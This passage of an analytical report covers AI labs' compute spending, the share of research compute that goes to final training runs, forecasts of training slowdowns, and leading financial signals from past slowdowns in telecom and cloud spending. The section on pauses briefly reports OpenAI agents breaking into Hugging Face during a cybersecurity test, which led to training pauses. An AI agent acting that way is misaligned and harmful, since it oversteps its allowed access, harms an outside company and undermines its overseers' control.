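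There are also limits to how much more Anthropic could spend on computing. In early 2025 it spent twice its revenue, and investors had to cover a gap of about $1.2 billion over half a year. If it did so again on annual revenue of $140 billion, the gap would be $140 billion, more than the $107 billion it raised in November's listing and private sale combined.

### OpenAI's compute bill

OpenAI's figures are less reliable, but they also show how much of its research compute went to final training runs. Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. These listed the year's costs as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, the last being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion, and combined it with training for a total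 of $5 billion because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes the two.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. The final runs totaled about $500 million, which left about $4.5 billion for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

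Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched each lab's research spending with the models it released one quarter later. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain, and without that cost the share drops to about 12 percent.

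These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

If Anthropic divides its research compute in a similar way, it spent at an annual rate of $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion on final training runs for all its models in the first half of 2026. A lab could double that spending without any visible change in its accounts, so the formula is of little use for estimating spending on the next final run, though it is useful for estimating research compute.

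The same three factors can be roughly combined for OpenAI. The August run rate from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) serves as a crude estimate of its full-year revenue for 2025 and 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 3.7 | about 13 | over 40 |
| Compute spending, $ billion | 6.8 | about 16 | about 50 |
| Compute spending ÷ revenue | 1.8 | 1.2 | up to 1.25 |
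| Research share of compute | 74% | 50–56% | unknown |
| Research compute, $ billion | 5 | 8–9 | 25 at a 50% share |

The 2026 spending figure comes from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about as fast as its revenue since 2025, so unlike Anthropic, it has not built up much room to spend more. If its revenue growth slowed to a doubling each year and it kept tripling its compute, its ratio of compute spending to revenue would pass its 2024 level of 1.8 within a year.

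In 2025 OpenAI's total compute spending grew 2.4-fold, but its research compute grew only 1.6- to 1.8-fold because a larger share went to serving customers. Research's share would have to drop more in 2026 than it did in 2025 for research compute to plateau. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, the share would have to fall to about a fifth for research compute to stay within 20 percent of its 2025 level.

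In a comparison published in November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Its cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, and the gap has since narrowed sharply. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was 4.8 times as high as a year earlier, so growth had not slowed by September. Only an annual plan is public for OpenAI, so a shortfall in the autumn might not become known until early 2027.

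### From a spending plan to a slowdown date

A lab's own projections can also indicate, years in advance, when a slowdown will come. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses an OpenAI projection to estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the horizon for 50 percent reliability on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

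Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve as labs spend compute on experiments, although new ideas get harder to find. Once that process settles down, algorithmic progress grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, then

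future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of something that rises 3.3-fold a year gives 1.8-fold a year, not 1.65-fold. At OpenAI, compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on two families of openly published AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the amount of training compute differs, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in every family. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in their 30 data points, and 95 percent after they corrected for models that had too little training data for their size. The line flattened somewhat at the top. They call the evidence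 consistent with the theory but not decisive.

The estimated slowdown date is based on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection converts dollars into computing by assuming that chips keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, and after 2030 it holds growth at the rate forecast for 2029 to 2030. Projected compute follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On that path, AI systems that can do a month-long task half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

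OpenAI has since raised its plans, but they still seem to imply that spending growth will slow. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. If spending grew at the same rate, it would rise from $50 billion in 2026 to about $125 billion in 2027. The latest reported plan of $856 billion through 2030 would then leave about $680 billion for 2028 through 2030, enough for spending to grow only 33 percent a year.

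If chip performance per dollar improved by 49 percent a year, that spending growth would double compute each year. In the model, the time horizon would then double about every 12 months instead of every seven. If spending stayed flat, it would double about every 21 months. The inputs are rough, and companies may change their 2028 plans again before signing contracts.

The model's most contestable assumption is that experimental compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues let staff numbers matter too, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, which changes little. But the assumption also rules out AI speeding up research without more compute. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which Becker also worked on, predicts that compute limits will slow progress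 only "somewhat," because labs would invest more in algorithms. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress.

If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delays get longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, the date for week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

### Pauses that financial data would miss

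These calculations all assume that labs train as much as they can afford. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28.

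The delay would barely show in OpenAI's finances. If half of the company's $50 billion compute bill for the year goes to research, and a tenth of that half to final runs, two weeks of final runs cost about $100 million, or 0.2 percent of the bill. Even that amount would still have appeared in the accounts, since OpenAI rents its chips and could have used them for other work.

A long pause could make a lab's finances look better. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, and in the first half of 2026 it earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If it had cut research from 66 to 40 percent of its computing for safety reasons and sold the freed capacity at the same rate, its revenue would have doubled to about $32 billion and its compute spending would have dropped to 0.28 times revenue. Demand was probably not large enough to use all of the freed capacity.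 But an observer who took a falling ratio as a sign that labs can spend more would have concluded from the pause that training budgets had room to grow.

Longer pauses are a realistic possibility. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

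After another incident on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. None of this kept investors from funding Anthropic, which raised its $107 billion two months after Amodei's essay.

If the labs agreed to limit training, the first evidence would be their own announcements and the absence of expected model releases. Earlier chip orders and contracts would keep spending high for a year or more. The limit would show up sooner in Anthropic's quarterly accounts than in total spending, because the cost of serving customers would start to grow faster than the company's total compute costs.

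## The order in which signals turned in past slowdowns

In late 2026, some companies in the AI industry were paying much more to borrow while spending on chips kept climbing. Past slowdowns are the only evidence of how often financing tightens before spending slows, and few of them resemble the AI boom. Four are similar enough to be useful. Only one of them, a stall in the largest AI training runs after 2017, concerns training directly. The others are the telecom bust that began in 2000 and lulls in cloud spending in 2019 and 2023.

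Companies mostly report spending by quarter, so the peak in each episode is the last month of the quarter with the highest spending. As before, a signal's lead is the number of months from when outsiders could read it to the peak, so +3 means three months before the peak and −3 means three months after.

### Telecom equipment, 2000 to 2002

Phone companies raced to lay fiber-optic cable and build mobile networks in the late 1990s. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. They trace both to changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly inaccurate. Like today's smaller AI cloud companies, the newer carriers lost money and paid for their networks with bonds, bank loans and new shares. Antoniewicz (2001), in *Financing of Publicly-Traded “New Economy” Firms in the United States*,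 a Federal Reserve Board paper, found that carriers with weak credit ratings raised their capex by 50 percent in 2000, to $33 billion, while those with strong ratings raised theirs by 29 percent, to $82 billion.

Lenders had become more cautious by then. Spreads on European carriers' bonds began to widen in May 2000, according to *The international debt securities market*, a review by Cohen and Remolona (2000) for the Bank for International Settlements. For highly rated carriers such as Deutsche Telekom, the spread doubled from about 0.35 percentage points in the spring to 0.7 in the autumn. In the United States, the spread on weakly rated carriers' bonds reached 12 percentage points in November, up from about 5 a year earlier, Antoniewicz reports. In late November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about as much as that 12-point spread.

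The European spreads widened partly because carriers were spending more. They had just bid about €92 billion for mobile licenses in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. The debt of the highly rated carriers had jumped from 110 percent of their equity to almost 145 percent in half a year, so lenders wanted more interest. The rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt in 2025 was an ambiguous signal for the same reason.

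The amounts raised fell next. Telecom companies sold $46.7 billion of international bonds in the second quarter of 2000 and $22.9 billion in the third. Deutsche Telekom sold nearly $17 billion of the second-quarter total, so without its sales the drop was closer to a quarter than a half. Weakly rated American carriers raised $7 billion from bonds in the second half of the year, 60 percent less than in the first.

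eWeek's *Debt Defying* (2001) describes carriers rushing to sell high-yield bonds in January 2001, after the market froze at the end of 2000. McLeodUSA raised $750 million on January 4, XO Communications followed with $517 million, and Global Crossing sold $1 billion. By April, spreads were back in record territory, so the January sales had been a false sign of recovery. All three companies had filed for bankruptcy by June 2002.

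Spreads on all weakly rated American bonds, not only those of carriers, widened from May 2000. The Bank of England's *Interpreting movements in high-yield corporate bond market spreads* (2001) used the spread in a simple forecasting equation, which implied that the US economy would grow 0.9 percent in 2001. The average forecaster then expected 3 percent, and the economy grew about 1 percent. The article was cautious about the result because a few companies in deep trouble had pulled up the average spread. In its sample, the average rose by 0.91 points in the second half of 2000, but the median company's spread rose by only 0.48.

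Supplier loans were a less clear signal. Equipment makers lent carriers the money to buy their products, much as Broadcom and Google now back loans for Anthropic's chips. CFO magazine (2000) cites a Lehman Brothers estimate that Lucent's commitments to customers had more than doubled in a year to $7.2 billion in March 2000. Antoniewicz puts them at no more than about $5.5 billion at Lucent's year-end, so they may have started shrinking before spending peaked, though the two figures may not count the same things. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001) reports that Nortel's commitments were still $4.1 billion at the end of 2000 and fell to $2.8 billion by the end of March 2001.

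Losses on these loans came even later. Winstar, a carrier that owed Lucent $700 million, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). Lucent had set aside $340 million for all its customer loans that year, less than half what Winstar owed. Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by breaking a 1998 promise of $1 billion in financing. If Winstar was right, Lucent's decision to stop lending was a cause of the downturn as well as a sign of it.

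### Cisco's orders and its write-down

Cisco sold much of the equipment that directed internet traffic. Klayman, in *Cisco Q2 earnings, sales miss expectations*, reports that its chief executive, John Chambers, said orders softened in mid-December 2000 and stayed soft through January. Chambers blamed a sharp cut in American companies' capital spending, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). This report therefore uses December 2000 as the date of the spending peak. The true peak in carriers' spending could be a few months off, because the date comes from a supplier explaining a missed forecast, and Cisco's customers included manufacturers as well as carriers.

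Outsiders learned of the slump at the end of January, when Chambers told journalists that business had been slow. Revenue still looked healthy. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2001) shows sales of $6.75 billion for the quarter to January 27, up 55 percent from a year earlier and 3.5 percent from the quarter before. The warning was on the balance sheet, where inventories had doubled in six months, from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, and raw materials had risen more than sixfold. Cisco had been buying scarce components early to secure its supply, as Nvidia now does with memory.

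Cisco's delivery times were also falling, which the company presented as good news. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Cisco misses earnings forecast*, Chambers said customers had been waiting eight to twelve weeks for some products and now waited four or five. Shorter waits also remove the reason to order the same equipment twice, so some customers were probably cancelling duplicate orders while others cut their budgets, and nobody outside Cisco could distinguish the two.

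Cisco's own forecasts were no better. In February it expected sales to be flat or down by up to 5 percent in the next quarter, and to rise 40 percent for the fiscal year. On April 16, Cisco (2001) said that sales for the quarter would fall about 30 percent. Its finance chief explained, "Business demand consistently exceeded our expectations throughout most of calendar year 2000." Cisco (2001) reported quarterly sales of $4.73 billion on May 8. Sales for the full year rose only 18 percent.

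The write-down was the last of these signals to arrive. Cisco announced an inventory charge of about $2.5 billion in April and booked $2.25 billion. It later reversed $187 million of that, mainly because settling with suppliers cost less than expected. The annual report from Cisco (2001) shows that by July it had settled purchase commitments for which it had reserved $329 million, paying $129 million less than that, or about 60 percent of the reserved amount. Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments could be much harder to settle, since a few memory makers hold most of them.

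The whole sequence, from wider spreads to the write-down, took eleven months. Carriers went on cutting their budgets through 2002.

### The largest AI training runs, 2017 to 2020

The only recorded slowdown in training runs themselves began while cloud companies were expanding quickly. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 and better known as "AI and Compute," estimated that the training compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program Google's DeepMind announced in October 2017, used about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, the image recognition system that set off the deep learning boom. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years.

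The main reason for doubt was cost. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out two months later that runs growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars and that the world's total hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If compute grew tenfold and chips became 1.4 times better per dollar each year, the hardware bill would grow about sevenfold a year, and a $5 million bill would pass $1 trillion in a little over six years.

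The largest training runs nearly stopped growing long before money could have run out. Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in computing between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a run would have to be about 100 times the size of GPT-3 to return to the trend line, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The gap may have been larger, because the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 allow for nine doublings at OpenAI's rate, or growth of about 550 times, which would put GPT-3 about 370 times below the trend.

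But the stall may reflect AlphaGo Zero more than spending. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate only to within a factor of 2 or 3, so a difference of 1.5 times can't show whether GPT-3 used more or less computing than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was also unusual because it generated its own training data by playing millions of games against itself. Among language models, computing kept rising steeply. GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as much as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced 15 months earlier. One exceptional run can make the whole field look flat until another kind of model catches up, and the line through Grok 4 may be making it look flat now.

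The pause did not appear in any financial signal. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, nearly doubled its capex in 2018, and Nvidia's data center revenue rose by about half. GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million by the estimate Lyzhov used, or less than 0.02 percent of the four largest cloud companies' capex in 2019. Spending on the largest run could have doubled or halved without noticeably changing any figure that investors watched. A $1 billion run today would be only about 0.14 percent of the four companies' capex forecasts for 2026.

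One financial signal correctly indicated that spending would rise again, but it came at the end of the pause. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper, and built the cluster that OpenAI used to train the model. For outsiders, AI labs' funding was a better indicator than chip sales.

### A forecast that cost would end the growth

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University forecast that growth in training compute would soon slow and might already have begun to. Training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. CSET thought labs almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace. It expected progress to come increasingly from better algorithms and more specialized systems, and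 advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power.

CSET was right that growth in training compute would slow. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with more than tenfold a year in the trend OpenAI reported in 2018. From GPT-3 (about 3.1e23 FLOP) to GPT-4 (2.1e25), it grew about 4.4-fold a year.

The forecast was a poor guide to spending, however. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months after CSET's report, on a cluster that Cottier and colleagues value at $800 million. Cost could have stopped the growth only if nobody was willing to pay, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, showed investors that large models could earn money. People who now expect a plateau because the next cluster looks unaffordable face the same problem, since they can predict the price of a cluster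 fairly well but not the revenue that would justify it.

### Cloud spending, 2018 to 2019

The cloud companies' capex had its first modern pause in 2019. The table shows combined cash spending on property and equipment, excluding leases, at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta). Nvidia's quarters end a month later than the other companies' quarters. DRAM is the ordinary working memory in servers, phones and computers, and its price here is the contract price large buyers paid for a standard 8-gigabit chip.

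| Quarter | Four companies' capex, $ billion | Nvidia data center revenue, $ million | DRAM price at quarter end, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2018 | 16 | 701 | 8.1 |
| April–June 2018 | 16 | 760 | 8.2 |
| July–September 2018 | 16 | 792 | 8.2 |
| October–December 2018 | 19 | 679 | 7.3 |
| January–March 2019 | 14 | 634 | 4.6 |
| April–June 2019 | 17 | 655 | 3.3 |
| July–September 2019 | 18 | 726 | 2.9 |
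| October–December 2019 | 19 | 968 | 2.8 |

Capex peaked in December 2018 and fell by about 25 percent in one quarter. It totaled $69 billion in 2019, up 3 percent after a rise of more than 60 percent in 2018, which makes 2019 a plateau under the 20 percent rule.

Memory prices began falling in October 2018, two months before capex peaked. They were much less useful for spotting the recovery, since they fell throughout 2019 while spending began recovering that spring. They also fell from October 2021, more than a year before the next capex peak, when phone and computer makers were the buyers cutting back. Because the lead ranged from two to fourteen months, a fall in memory prices gives little idea of when to expect a slowdown.

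Nvidia warned on January 28, 2019, that its sales had fallen well short of its forecast, partly because data center customers had become cautious and some deals had not closed. The warning came a month after capex peaked but three months before the cloud companies reported that their capex had dropped. A supplier's revenue can therefore fall after spending turns and still be the earliest available news of the turn.

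Spending guidance was late or wrong. In early February 2019, two months after the peak, Alphabet said its capex would grow much more slowly that year. In October 2018, Facebook had forecast 2019 capex of $18 billion to $20 billion, which implied growth of at least 29 percent. It cut the forecast repeatedly and spent less than $16 billion.

Training did not slow when capex did. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of the lull, which lasted longer than total capex indicates. The four companies' combined capex jumped 38 percent in 2020, but most of the increase came from Amazon, which doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic. The other three companies' combined capex rose only from $52 billion in 2019 to $55 billion in 2020.

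### Spending cuts, 2022 to 2023

Meta's forecasts for 2023 are the clearest recent case of a hyperscaler lowering its guidance step by step.

| Date of forecast | Meta's capex for 2023, $ billion |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2022 | 34–39 |
| November 9, 2022 | 34–37 |
| February 1, 2023 | 30–33 |
| July 26, 2023 | 27–30 |
| October 25, 2023 | 27–29 |
| Actual spending | 28 |

Meta spent 23 percent less than the midpoint of its first forecast, and 12 percent less than it had spent in 2022. Shareholders had objected before it cut anything. Its stock fell by about a quarter the day after the October forecast, and Meta lowered the top of the range two weeks later, when it announced 11,000 layoffs. It made a much larger cut in February. The four companies haven't trimmed their plans since Alphabet's record fall in October 2026, but Meta's example suggests a response could come with the January forecasts.

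The four companies' combined spending peaked at about $39 billion in the December 2022 quarter, then fell to about $34 billion in each of the next two quarters. The annual total slipped from about $151 billion to $148 billion, another plateau. Amazon's spending fell by more than the total did, mostly because it built fewer warehouses.

A warning appeared even earlier in Nvidia's accounts, in August 2022. Revenue was $1.4 billion below the company's forecast, mostly because sales of gaming chips had collapsed, and Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for inventory and supply commitments it no longer needed. In November it took another $700 million in charges, largely because of weaker demand for data center chips in China. Data center revenue then dipped from $3.8 billion to $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023. The fastest growth of the AI chip boom came after these charges,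 with data center revenue reaching $10.3 billion two quarters later.

Training compute kept rising throughout this period. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4, trained in 2022, at about 2e25 FLOP and the leading models trained in 2024 at possibly 3e26, roughly fifteen times as much. Epoch AI's figures for some of the 2024 models are lower, though still well above GPT-4. Meta's guidance had fallen the furthest of any company's, yet its training runs grew even faster. Llama 2, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to about 8.4e23 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 took 3.8e25 FLOP a year later, about 45 times as much.

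Meta's October 2022 forecast attributed almost all of the planned growth in capex to AI, and in July 2023 the company attributed its latest cut to savings on servers not used for AI and to delayed projects. The capex total alone did not show the reasons for these changes. Funding for AI labs was also rising. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, nine days before Meta's largest cut.

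### Leads and lags

The table gives each signal's lead in months and the month in which outsiders could read it. An empty cell means the signal had no clear reading in that episode.

| Signal | Telecom (peak December 2000) | AI training runs (record set October 2017) | Cloud (peak December 2018) | Spending cuts (peak December 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financing terms | +7 (carriers' spreads, May 2000) | no turn | | +2 (Meta's share price, October 2022) |
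| Supplier loans | mixed (Lucent before the peak, Nortel after) | | | |
| Buyers' spending guidance | | no turn | −2 (Alphabet, February 2019) | +1 (Meta, November 2022) |
| Orders | −1 (Cisco, January 2001) | | −1 (Nvidia, January 2019) | |
| Memory prices | | no turn | +2 (October 2018) | +14 (October 2021) |
| Sellers' revenue | −4 (Cisco, April 2001) | no turn | −1 (Nvidia, January 2019) | −2 (Nvidia data centers, February 2023) |
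| Inventory charges | −4 (Cisco, April 2001) | | | +4 (Nvidia, August 2022) |
| Did the largest training runs stall? | | yes, in the published record | no | no |

Financing terms gave the longest useful warning, but buyers depended heavily on lenders only in the telecom case. Guidance turned at about the same time as spending. Sellers' revenue lagged by one to four months every time, so it was the most consistent signal here but a poor early warning. Inventory charges came after the peak in one case and before it in the other, and the early charge was mostly for gaming chips.

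Some of these leads depend on judgment calls. Dating the telecom spreads from their second jump, after the German license auction in August 2000, would cut the lead from seven months to four. The table also includes only periods in which some kind of spending slowed, so it can't show how often a signal turned without a slowdown following. For example, spreads on risky corporate bonds widened after Russia defaulted in 1998, but Antoniewicz notes that investors still welcomed bonds from weakly rated carriers, and the telecom boom lasted two more years. In that case, spreads on the borrowers who pay for the equipment were a better signal than spreads in general.

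The evidence for training budgets is even thinner. Hyperscaler capex has leveled off twice, and the largest training runs did not level off either time. Those two cases may understate how closely capex and training are tied now. Nvidia's data center sales to all its customers equaled about 4 percent of the four companies' capex in 2018 and 10 percent in 2022, whereas chips and other short-lived equipment now take about three-quarters of Microsoft's. A drop in capex in 2027 would be harder for the labs to escape. In the one case where training runs did stall, spending on research compute was probably still rising, so there is no past plateau in training budgets that could show how early a signal came.
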